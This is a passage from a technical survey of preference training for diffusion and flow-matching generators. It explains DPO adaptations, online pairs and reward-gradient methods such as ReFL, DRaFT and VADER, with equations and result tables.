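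On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most of the measured gain for GenEval, text rendering and ImageReward, a model of human preferences, came at high noise. For PickScore, HPSv2 and two other rewards, the gain was close to uniform across noise levels. This suggests that TempFlow-GRPO's heavier weighting of the early, high-noise steps suits layout and text better than it suits general human preference, at least as PickScore and HPSv2 measure it.

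ReCAST had a modest effect on training. It uses DiffusionNFT's loss, so its weights apply to noise levels instead of individual actions. Chen and colleagues compared it with fixed weights in 15 matched pairs of runs for each of two sets of four rewards. With text rendering in the set, ReCAST raised the combined reward from 2.867 to 2.920 and did better in 11 pairs, but the average gain was barely larger than its variation between random seeds. With GenEval in the set, the two methods tied. Four automatic judges not used in training scored ReCAST higher on average in both settings, and it won between 9 and 13 of the 15 pairs on these scores. In the text setting, a multimodal language model chose ReCAST's pictures 57% of the time. Spreading the reward evenly is crude in theory, but it reduced performance fairly little in these runs.

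## How was training directly on preference pairs adapted?

Policy-gradient training generates new outputs in every round and scores them with a reward model or a rule. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the generator until its probabilities agree with the labels in a collection of preference pairs. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the loss contains the probability of each finished output, which is hard to compute for diffusion models. Researchers who applied DPO to images, video and 3D objects had to find a substitute for that probability or use a kind of output whose probability could be computed.

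### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual RLHF objective of average reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[r(c,x)-\beta\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right]=\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^*\big)$$

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

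Here $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities in $p^*$ add up to 1 and doesn't depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $p^*$, the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer scores 0.3 more than another, its odds relative to the other are about 20 times what they were in the reference model.

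This result was already known, and it isn't much use by itself, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Now put the model in training in place of $p^*$. If $x^w$ is the preferred output and $x^l$ the rejected one, making the human choices as probable as possible means minimising

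$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big],\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred output and away from the rejected one. Training starts from the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected one raises the margin to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63.

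Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $1/(1+e^m)$. The weight starts at 0.5, then shrinks towards 0 for pairs the model clearly ranks correctly and grows towards 1 for pairs it ranks badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the log-ratio can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, so using it as the reward doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn.

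In the DPO paper's tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### A bound in place of the probability

Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators in 2023 and called the result Diffusion-DPO. They replaced the missing log-probabilities with a bound. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) and an appendix to *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) between them set out the derivation, which has four steps:

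1. Compare paths instead of pictures. The probability of a whole denoising path is a product over its steps, so the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is a sum of terms that are easy to compute. The margin for a pair of pictures becomes an average over the paths that lead to them.
2. Take the average outside the loss. The function $\log(1+e^{-m})$ curves upwards, so the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss at the average margin. This is Jensen's inequality, and it means that training on the average loss minimises an upper bound on the loss DPO calls for.
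3. Make the paths by adding noise. Nobody can readily sample the paths by which a model would have reached a given picture, so the method adds noise to the finished picture and uses the noisy versions.
4. Use one noise level at a time. Each update picks a random step for the pair and multiplies its term by the number of steps.

Since every step is a Gaussian draw, its log-ratio comes down to a difference between squared errors. Write $d_\theta=\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c,t)\|^2$ for the trained model's error in predicting the noise that was added to a picture, and $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss is still the average of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, but the margin is now

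$$m=-s\Big[\big(d^{\,w}_\theta-d^{\,w}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\big(d^{\,l}_\theta-d^{\,l}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

where $s$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose the trained model's error on the preferred picture is 0.10 and the reference model's is 0.12. On the rejected picture, the errors are 0.15 and 0.13. The trained model's error is therefore 0.02 lower than the reference model's on the preferred picture and 0.02 higher on the rejected one, so the bracket is -0.04. With a scale of 50, the margin is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. The pair's weight in the next update is 0.12, about a quarter of what it was at the start.

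This method adds a comparison to ordinary diffusion training. It needs only finished pictures and two networks, without a sampler or stored paths. *Advantage Weighted Matching* later used the same kind of bound in a policy gradient.

According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), the Diffusion-DPO team trained the image generator SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset with more than 851,000 human comparisons. The trained model's pictures were more visually appealing and matched the prompt better than those from the original SDXL or from a larger version with an extra refinement stage. A variant trained on AI-generated preferences did about as well.

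### What the bound gives up

The bound is tight only if every noise level gives the same margin. If a pair has a margin of 4 at one noise level and 0 at another, the loss at the average margin of 2 is 0.13, but the average of the two losses is 0.36. When people prefer a picture for its layout, most of the difference between the two pictures may show up at high noise. The bound still penalizes the small margins at low noise, so training keeps trying to widen them. This is the same crude credit assignment as in GRPO when it gives every step the same advantage.

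The noisy pictures also only approximate the model's own denoising paths. They would match exactly if the model perfectly reversed the noising process, but no trained network does so exactly, and the approximation may get worse as training moves the model further from its starting point.

Another weakness is that the loss depends on relative errors, so it can fall even if the model isn't getting better at producing what people liked. Suppose the trained model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.14 on the preferred picture and from 0.13 to 0.19 on the rejected one. The bracket is again -0.04 and the loss is again 0.13, although the model has become worse at both pictures. DPO for text has a similar weakness, because its margin also depends only on a difference.

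Other methods make different compromises. D3PO treats each denoising step as a separate decision and applies the preference between two pictures to the steps that actually produced them. *SEE-DPO* (2024) objects that this assumes the better picture came from a better step at every point, which may be too strong an assumption. SPO avoids it by generating several candidates at each step and comparing them. However, this brings back a reward model, which has to be trained to judge noisy, half-finished pictures.

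### DPO for flow matching

Adapting Diffusion-DPO to flow-matching models only requires measuring the error in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for a video generator with 1 billion parameters in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and called the method Flow-DPO. Unlike GRPO, it didn't need a new, random sampler to train flow-matching models, because Diffusion-DPO never runs the sampler during training.

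As in Flow-GRPO, the noise in a half-finished output equals $x_t+(1-t)v$, where $v$ is the velocity. A mistake in the velocity therefore causes a mistake $(1-t)$ times as large in the implied noise, and the squared errors differ by a factor of $(1-t)^2$. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives

$$m=-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\Big[\big(\|v^w-v_\theta(x^w_t)\|^2-\|v^w-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t)\|^2\big)-\big(\|v^l-v_\theta(x^l_t)\|^2-\|v^l-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

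with $\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$. At $t=0.1$, when the video is almost clean, $\beta_t$ is $0.81\beta$. At $t=0.9$ it is $0.01\beta$, so the model has to shift its relative errors 81 times as far to reach the same margin.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tried this version and a simpler one in which $\beta_t$ is a constant. They also compared both with supervised training on the preferred clips alone and with reward-weighted regression (RWR), an older method that starts from the same optimal model $p^*$. Their RWR loss is the ordinary flow-matching error multiplied by $e^{r}$:

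$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{r(c,x)}\,\big\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights a clip 2.7 times as much if its reward is 1 than if its reward is 0. But it trains the model towards both clips, and never away from a bad one.

The training pairs were clips from 12 existing video generators. People had compared the clips, but these experiments used new labels from a reward model trained on those comparisons. The same reward model also scored the results. The table shows the percentage of prompts in one of the three prompt sets on which the reward model scored the trained model above the starting model. It also shows the total score on VBench, a separate automatic video benchmark.

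| Method | VBench total | Visual quality wins | Motion quality wins | Text match wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.19 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Supervised, preferred clips only | 82.31 | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| RWR | 82.27 | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$ | 80.90 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 83.41 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

The step-dependent version, which follows from the mathematics, did much worse than the constant version. Its clips looked and moved better according to the reward model but matched the prompt less often than before training, and its VBench score fell by more than two points. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The step-dependent version still won more often than the constant version on motion quality, on all three prompt sets. When the team trained for text match alone, the constant version won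 65% of comparisons on the same prompts, against 56% for the step-dependent version and 50% for RWR.

Why a constant $\beta$ works better isn't settled. $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model, so the derived schedule constrains the model least when the video is mostly noise, and Liu, Liu and colleagues report that it overfits there. But the same small factor also multiplies each update at high noise, which should slow the overfitting. Liu, Liu and colleagues also suggest that changing $\beta$ from step to step trains the network unevenly, since one set of weights handles every noise level. They note that in ordinary diffusion training, dropping a weight that the derivation calls for improved the samples. An earlier attempt at DPO for flow matching left the model worse than before training, which they also blame on the schedule.

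Since the reward model provided both the labels and the win rates, the high win rates mostly show that Flow-DPO fits a given reward model well. On VBench, it scored only 0.22 points higher than the starting model, with slightly lower quality and better prompt matching. Human evaluators also preferred the constant version to the starting model, which is better evidence. Long training still made the videos considerably worse. To limit the damage, the team trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and they suggest mixing in supervised training on good videos in future.

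### Pairs chosen by automatic scores

A few weeks earlier, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had applied Diffusion-DPO to video in *VideoDPO*. They kept the original loss and focused on making the preference pairs, because paying people to compare videos is expensive.

VideoDPO took 10,000 prompts written by users of video generators and had the model being trained make four clips for each. A set of existing models then gave every clip a combined score, called OmniScore, which covers the sharpness and attractiveness of single frames, the consistency of the subject and background, flicker, smoothness, the amount of movement, and how well the clip matches the prompt. The highest-scoring clip became the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. No person compared the clips, so human judgement entered only through any ratings used to train the scoring models.

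Training also gives some pairs more weight than others. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as weighting by the gap between the two scores, but the actual formula uses how rare the scores are:

$$w_{\mathrm{pair}}=\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{f(s^w)\,f(s^l)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $f$ is the share of all clips that have about the same score, $b$ is a constant set near the share of the most common score, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the weighting. With $\alpha=1$, a pair whose scores are a quarter as common as the most common score gets four times the weight. Most clips score near the middle, so a pair with an unusually good clip and an unusually bad one gets a high weight, but so would a pair of excellent clips that hardly differ.

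On the open video model VideoCrafter2, the VBench total rose from 80.44 to 81.93, with most of the gain in matching the prompt. Two other models improved by 0.85 and 0.50 points. Several tests on VideoCrafter2 show how much the choice of pairs matters:

| Training data | VBench total |
|---|---|
| No further training | 80.44 |
| Supervised training on the winners only | 78.78 |
| Pairs without weights | 80.89 |
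| All possible pairs from four clips | 81.32 |
| Best against worst of three clips | 81.51 |
| Least distinct quarter of pairs removed | 81.42 |
| Least distinct three quarters removed | 80.08 |
| Best against worst of four, all prompts (chosen version) | 81.93 |

Training on one clear pair per prompt worked better than training on every pair that could be formed from four clips. But dropping prompts with unclear pairs made results worse, probably because the model then saw less varied prompts. The poor result for supervised training agrees with the Flow-DPO comparison and with DiffusionNFT, where the reward collapsed when training ignored the bad pictures. All three results suggest that visual generators learn a lot from bad outputs.

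The VBench total doesn't show that VideoCrafter2's movement got worse. The model's score for the amount of movement fell from 42.5 to 32.6 and for smoothness from 97.7 to 92.2, even though OmniScore includes both qualities. The amount of movement rose on the other two models, so the loss isn't inevitable. Liu, Wu and colleagues show examples in which objects became more stable over time, but VBench's subject consistency scores fell slightly on all three models. A single label for a whole clip can't separate good frames from bad motion, and later methods such as DenseDPO try to improve on this. VBench also inspired OmniScore's categories, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

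### Comparisons while shaping one 3D object

DreamFusion's loop adjusts a single object instead of training a generator, so there is no $p_\theta$ to put in the DPO loss. *DreamDPO* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) added preference pairs to that loop.

Each round renders the object from one camera position and adds two different samples of noise to the picture. The image model removes the noise from each in a single step, which gives two guesses at what the view should look like. A reward model, by default one trained on human preferences between images, picks the better guess. The object then moves towards the winner and away from the loser:

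$$\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\Big(\big(\hat\epsilon(x^w_t;c,t)-\epsilon^w\big)-\big(\hat\epsilon(x^l_t;c,t)-\epsilon^l\big)\Big)\frac{\partial x}{\partial\psi}\right]$$

The first half is DreamFusion's update, computed with the winning noise. The second half subtracts the same update, computed with the losing noise. DreamDPO keeps only the use of a winner and a loser from DPO. It has no reference model or KL penalty, so DPO's derivation doesn't apply.

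In this form, the method didn't produce realistic objects. Both noisy pictures come from the same rendering, so the two guesses are often nearly the same, and pushing the object away from one sends it in an arbitrary direction. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract the loser's update only when the two scores differ by at least 0.001. Otherwise, they only pull the object towards the winner. VideoDPO had a milder version of the same problem, and both methods address it by relying less on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

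One argument for using comparisons in 3D generation is that the judge only has to rank two pictures correctly. Earlier work on 3D preferences optimized the object for a high absolute score, which requires the score itself to be accurate. A general multimodal model can also provide the ranking by answering a question about each picture, such as whether it shows the right number of objects.

Zhou and colleagues compared DreamDPO with 13 other methods on 110 prompts, using GPT-4V as the judge and converting its choices into Elo ratings. DreamDPO's overall rating was 1203, against 1098 for MVDream, the method it builds on, and 1179 for the best of the others. The ratings for plausible shape were closer, at 1172 for DreamDPO and 1148 for MVDream. These gains are based on an AI model's judgement, and the judge used in training was given only one view at a time. Making an object took about two hours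 on one GPU.

### Meshes written as text

A mesh can also be represented as a sequence of tokens. In the simplest version, each triangle is nine numbers, three coordinates for each corner, with every coordinate rounded to one of a fixed set of values. A transformer can generate these numbers one at a time, as a language model generates words, and compute the exact probability of the whole mesh. *DeepMesh* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) could therefore use the DPO loss for text unchanged. The only difference is that the prompt is a point cloud outlining the desired shape.

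DeepMesh's encoding shortens the plain token sequence by 72%, but the average training mesh has about 8,000 triangles and still takes around 20,000 tokens. The model's window holds 9,000, so Zhao and colleagues cut long meshes into windows and trained on one at a time, during both ordinary training and DPO. A person's judgement of a whole mesh thus becomes a label on each of its pieces, including pieces that did not affect the judgement.

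The model generated two meshes for each point cloud to form a pair. A program then measured the Chamfer distance between each mesh and the true shape, which is the typical distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other. If both meshes were too far off, the team discarded them. If only one was accurate, it won automatically. If both were accurate, volunteers chose the better-looking one. The final set had 5,000 pairs. Using both measurements and volunteers makes sense because a measurement can detect a hole or a missing leg, but no existing model could score how neatly the triangles were arranged.

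DPO lowered DeepMesh's Chamfer distance on 100 test meshes from 0.100 to 0.088. In a user study, DeepMesh received 37% of the votes with DPO and 34% without it, while two older generators received 19% and 10%. DPO therefore had only a small effect on appearance, and most of DeepMesh's lead in the votes came from its encoding and pretraining.

Other token-based mesh generators, including Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT, also adopted forms of DPO, using rules to score the meshes. Newer diffusion and flow-matching generators are much faster because they produce the whole mesh in parallel, but they don't give the exact probability of a mesh. *PostMesh* (2026) reports the first preference training for a generator of this kind, using samples from the model itself. Whether DPO carries over to 3D objects therefore depends mostly on how the generator represents them, since for DPO a mesh written as tokens is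 more like a paragraph of text than like a mesh made by flow matching.

### Fixed pairs go out of date

DPO saves effort by reusing a fixed set of pairs, but those pairs describe the model's mistakes less accurately as the model changes. For example, a rejected picture with six fingers is of little use for training a model that no longer draws six fingers. The problem can exist from the start if other models made the pairs, as with Flow-DPO's 12 generators. Rafailov and colleagues reduce it for text by first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. Lamba and colleagues point out that a reward model also goes out of date if nobody updates it, as happened in the Pong experiment of Christiano and colleagues.

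The obvious response is to collect new pairs during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes the usual method for text, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, another language model labels pairs of them, and the current model is trained on those pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares online DPO, which collects new pairs, with offline DPO, which uses a fixed set, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Online DPO beat the starting model more often than offline DPO did on all five automatic measures, for example 82.5% against 69.8% on a human-preference score and 73.4% against 63.4% on aesthetics.

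The same experiment had the opposite result for supervised training on preferred pictures. It won 80.7% of comparisons on the human-preference score when it used the fixed human dataset, but only 46.6% when it used the model's own pictures, because the pictures in the dataset were better than the ones the model made quickly during training. Supervised training copies its examples, so it needs good ones, but DPO can learn from two mediocre pictures as long as one is clearly better and the model might have made both.

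For video, *Diffusion-APO* (2026) offers a fully online version and a compromise called half-online DPO. In the online version, the model makes two clips from different noise, and a ranking model trained on human labels picks the winner. Half-online DPO pairs a clip that people have already labelled with a new one, which counts as rejected if people liked the old clip and preferred if they disliked it. This gets more use out of scarce human labels, but it assumes that every new clip is worse than a good old one and better than a bad old one. That assumption weakens as the model improves, since some new clips will be better than the old ones people liked.

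Mesh generation has also moved away from fixed preference pairs. *Mesh-Pro* (2026) argues that training on them, as DeepMesh, Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT do, is inefficient and generalises poorly. It instead trains online, running generation and weight updates asynchronously.

Collecting new pairs requires the model to generate outputs throughout training and something to judge them. The judge is usually another model, so this brings back the reward model that DPO removed, though in a different role. It's unclear how much online DPO gains over policy gradients. In the DanceGRPO tests on Stable Diffusion, it barely raised the preference score and finished far behind GRPO, though that comparison comes from the paper that proposed DanceGRPO. Work on fixed pairs also continues. *FlowCPO* (2026) proposes a new loss for flow-matching models that learns from both the preferred and the rejected outputs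 in a fixed dataset.

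## When can the reward be passed straight back into the generator?

Policy gradients and DPO only use the judge's verdict, which is a score or a label for a finished output. But a reward model is normally a neural network, so software can also calculate how its score would change if any pixel of the picture changed. An image generator is a neural network too, and its output is continuous, so the calculation can carry on back through the generator to its weights. Researchers call the result the reward gradient. By the chain rule,

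$$\nabla_\theta\, r(c,x_0)=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

Suppose the reward for one pixel is $-(x-0.8)^2$, where $x$ is its brightness, and the generator currently makes it 0.5. The reward is -0.09 and its derivative is 0.6, so a slightly brighter pixel would score higher. A policy gradient would use only the -0.09, so it would need to compare the rewards of several random brightnesses to find the right direction. The reward gradient gives a direction for every pixel from a single picture.

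The reward has to be differentiable as well. A person's preference isn't differentiable, as Lamba and colleagues point out, but a network trained to predict it is. A count of the giraffes in a picture changes in whole numbers, so its derivative isn't useful, but an object detector's confidence that a giraffe is present changes smoothly. For other non-differentiable rewards, researchers can train a differentiable network as a substitute.

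### Why text breaks the chain

Each token of a text is a discrete choice. If "cat" has a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, a change to 0.61 and 0.39 usually leaves the chosen word the same. The reward then doesn't change, so its derivative is zero. Where the choice flips, the reward jumps and has no derivative. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they differentiate the log-probability of the choice instead of the choice itself.

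Approximate methods can get round this. Gumbel-softmax gives the reward model a weighted blend of the candidate words' internal vectors. The straight-through estimator picks a real word but treats the choice as continuous when calculating derivatives. Both methods introduce errors, which can build up over a long answer. With Gumbel-softmax, for example, the reward model may have to score a word that is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", though it was trained only on real text. The standard text pipeline uses neither method.

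Diffusion language models have the same problem, because they also fill each masked position with a discrete token. Ma and colleagues list about 30 methods and frameworks for training these models with rewards or preferences, and most focus on estimating likelihoods for a policy gradient or a preference loss. Passing reward gradients back therefore depends on having continuous output, which not all denoising generators produce.

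### ReFL: one step near the end

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, developed an early method of this kind for image generators. They first trained a reward model, also called ImageReward, on nearly 137,000 human comparisons. It agreed with individual annotators about 65% of the time, which is roughly as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Their tuning method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), then repeats these steps:

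1. Start from random noise and pick a random stopping point among the last 10 of 40 denoising steps.
2. Run the sampler to that point without storing what the computer would need to calculate derivatives.
3. Run the network once more, storing it this time, and jump straight to a guess at the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0=(x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$.
4. Score the guess with ImageReward and pass the derivative back through that one use of the network to its weights.

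Each round also includes some ordinary diffusion training on real pictures with captions, to slow down overfitting to the reward.

The jump has to come late because early guesses are too poor to judge. When Xu and colleagues scored the guesses at every step, all of them scored low up to about step 15. ImageReward scores could generally identify the pictures that would turn out well only after step 30. They also tried always using the last step, but report that training became very unstable and the results were bad.

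On prompts from real users, people preferred the ReFL version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the original in 59% of comparisons. They preferred a version fine-tuned on a dataset filtered by reward to the original in 55%, and a version trained on pictures weighted by their reward in only 40%. The evaluation didn't include a policy-gradient method such as DDPO.

### DRaFT: the whole chain, then less of it

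*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs the sampler to the end instead of jumping ahead, scores the finished picture and passes the derivative back through all 50 denoising steps. AlignProp, from about the same time, uses the same idea. Storing every calculation in 50 runs of the network would take too much memory, so DRaFT trains only LoRA weights and uses gradient checkpointing, which keeps only the input to each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

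The full chain turned out to work worse than a short one. Write $f_\theta$ for one denoising step, so that $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_s)}{\partial x_s}\right)\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on step $t$. The product in brackets measures how a change at that step spreads through all the later ones. For the first of 50 steps, it contains 49 factors. These factors are matrices, but ordinary numbers show the problem. If each were 1.2, the product would be about 7,600, and if each were 0.8, it would be about 0.00002. Early steps can therefore dominate the update or contribute almost nothing to it.

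Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded as the chain got longer. Past 30 steps, the gradient was almost at right angles to the one from the last step alone. Limiting the size of each update helped but didn't close the gap. They therefore tried a version called DRaFT-$K$, which passes the derivative back through only the last $K$ steps. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPSv2 preference model for 10,000 steps:

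| Method | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| Last step only | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

DRaFT-LV also uses only the last step, but it adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture twice and differentiates through the removal of that noise each time. This reduces the variance of the gradient. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as the plain last-step version and took around 10% more computing.

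Passing the reward back through only the last step worked well in DRaFT, although Xu and colleagues had found it unstable. Differences in set-up, such as DRaFT's use of LoRA, may explain the different results, but the two papers don't have enough evidence to confirm this.

Training through the last step can change more than fine detail, because the network uses the same weights at every step and what it learns at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching the new weights on for only part of the sampling. The pictures changed substantially only when the new weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps, and using them early on mattered too. After one of the longer runs, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. The early steps still get no direct signal about layout, so a shortened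 chain is probably better suited to style than to counting or placing objects.

On 45 simple animal prompts, DRaFT, which uses reward gradients, raised an aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which uses policy gradients. DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4 out of 10.

### More pixels, more feedback

A reward gradient provides a derivative for every pixel of every frame, whereas a policy gradient relies on one number for the whole video. The advantage of reward gradients should therefore grow with the size of the output. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*. They trained video generators for 100 steps at each of several resolutions, using either their reward-gradient method, VADER, or the policy-gradient method DDPO. VADER's lead in reward grew as the resolution increased.

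Most of VADER's rewards come from image models that score each frame separately: the LAION aesthetic predictor, which learned from 176,000 human ratings, HPSv2, PickScore and an object detector. When the goal is to remove books from a video, for example, the reward is one minus the detector's confidence that a book is present. Two other rewards use the whole clip. VideoMAE, an action classifier, gives the probability that the clip shows the requested action. V-JEPA, a model that predicts hidden parts of a video, gives a higher reward when the frames are easier to predict from one another. Only the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore learned from people's opinions of pictures, so only training with those three counts as RLHF.

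Memory is a bigger obstacle for video than for images because the amount needed grows with the number of frames. To save memory, VADER passes the derivative back through only one denoising step. The generators it trains produce compressed video, and it decodes only a random sample of the frames for the reward model. It saves more memory with LoRA, lower-precision numbers and gradient checkpointing. Training took 12 hours on average on two 48 GB GPUs, and the published code can run on a single 16 GB GPU.

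The following table compares rewards for text-to-video models. The first two rows use prompts left out of training, and the last uses training prompts.

| Reward | Starting model | DDPO | DPO | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 4.49 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 7.12 |
| HPSv2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Action classifier | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

VADER's reward began to level off within 12 GPU-hours, while DDPO and DPO had barely improved. But Prabhudesai and colleagues had adapted the DDPO and DPO code from image generation themselves. DanceGRPO later got large gains on video from policy gradients, though with far more hardware. The table is good evidence that VADER needs little compute, but it only weakly suggests that policy gradients can't train video models.

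People also compared VADER's clips with those of ModelScope, the generator it started from. They preferred VADER's for quality 79% of the time and for matching the prompt 61% of the time, with 100 responses to each question. There was no human comparison with DDPO or DPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that a reward that scores frames separately could favour a clip that barely moves, but say they didn't see this happen.

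### An update at every step

Shortening the chain leaves the early steps without a direct signal. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every step of a human motion generator its own reward. It reports that the product in the DRaFT equation shrank towards zero during training on human motion, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues saw with images.

EasyTune treats the current noisy motion as a fixed input, runs one denoising step, scores the result and updates the weights. It discards the stored calculation before starting the next step. Gradients therefore don't pass through a long chain of steps, where they could explode or vanish, and memory use stays the same however many steps the sampler takes.

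EasyTune has to score half-finished motions. With a deterministic sampler, it can estimate the clean motion in one step, as ReFL does, and score the estimate. Otherwise it uses a reward model that can score noisy motion directly. EasyTune argues that scoring noisy data is more practical for motion than for images because motion data is simpler and so easier to interpret through the noise.

This experiment had few human preferences to train on, so its preference pairs came from a retrieval model, which finds recorded motions that match a description. If the correct motion wasn't among the model's top 10 results, the correct motion became the preferred one and the top result became the rejected one. No person compared the motions, so the experiment uses RLHF's training method without human feedback.

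Tan and colleagues compared the methods on HumanML3D, a standard dataset of motions with descriptions, using the MLD generator. Text match is the share of motions for which an automatic matcher ranks the correct description first. FID measures how much the generated motions, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Text match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real motions | – | 0.511 | 0.002 |
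| MLD before tuning | 15.21 | 0.481 | 0.473 |
| ReFL (10-step setting) | 22.10 | 0.533 | 0.207 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 26.56 | 0.565 | 0.195 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 37.32 | 0.528 | 0.197 |
| EasyTune | 22.10 | 0.581 | 0.132 |

EasyTune also reached the same reward as DRaFT 7.3 times as fast, and it needed less than a third of the extra memory that full DRaFT did. Its advantage over the shortened methods is smaller, since ReFL used the same amount of memory and DRaFT through 10 steps came close on text match. Gains also varied between generators. FID fell by 59% for MLD when EasyTune used the one-jump reward, but by only 16% for MDM, an older model.

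Every tuned version in the table scores better than real recorded motion on matching its descriptions. This may be partly because some of the descriptions are loose, but it also suggests that the models have learned to score well with automatic matchers, since the reward model does a very similar job. The better FID is more reassuring because it means that the motions also became more realistic as a group.

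MotionRFT also uses reward gradients for motion, and DreamReward, Nabla-R2D3 and VIST3A use them for 3D objects.

### Finding the reward model's mistakes

The main objection to reward gradients is that they exploit a reward model's errors as efficiently as they find real improvements. The same calculation is a standard way to make adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier. Clark and colleagues deliberately trained Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shape but gained cat-like textures, which were apparently enough to change the classifier's label.

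Similar reward hacking also happened unintentionally. Training on the aesthetic predictor first improved the pictures, then made them all nearly the same. Training on preference models produced detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In VADER's tests with the action classifier, the donuts in "a person eating donuts" gained colours and sprinkles, which made the scene easier to distinguish from baking cookies. Policy gradients can cause reward hacking too, as happened in Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty, but a method that raises the reward much faster will probably cause it sooner.

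This makes high scores hard to interpret. In the DanceGRPO comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReFL scored much higher than DDPO on HPS-v2.1, but HPS-v2.1 was also DanceGRPO's training reward.

In Clark and colleagues' results, training on HPSv2 through the last step raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077. Doing the same with PickScore, another preference model, raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018, so most of the larger gain may be specific to HPSv2. It's also hard to believe that tuning made Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scored 0.354, so much better than the newer SDXL, which scored 0.277. ReFL's lead over DDPO could reflect better pictures, a closer fit to the reward model or both. To find out, people would have to compare the pictures without knowing which method made them.

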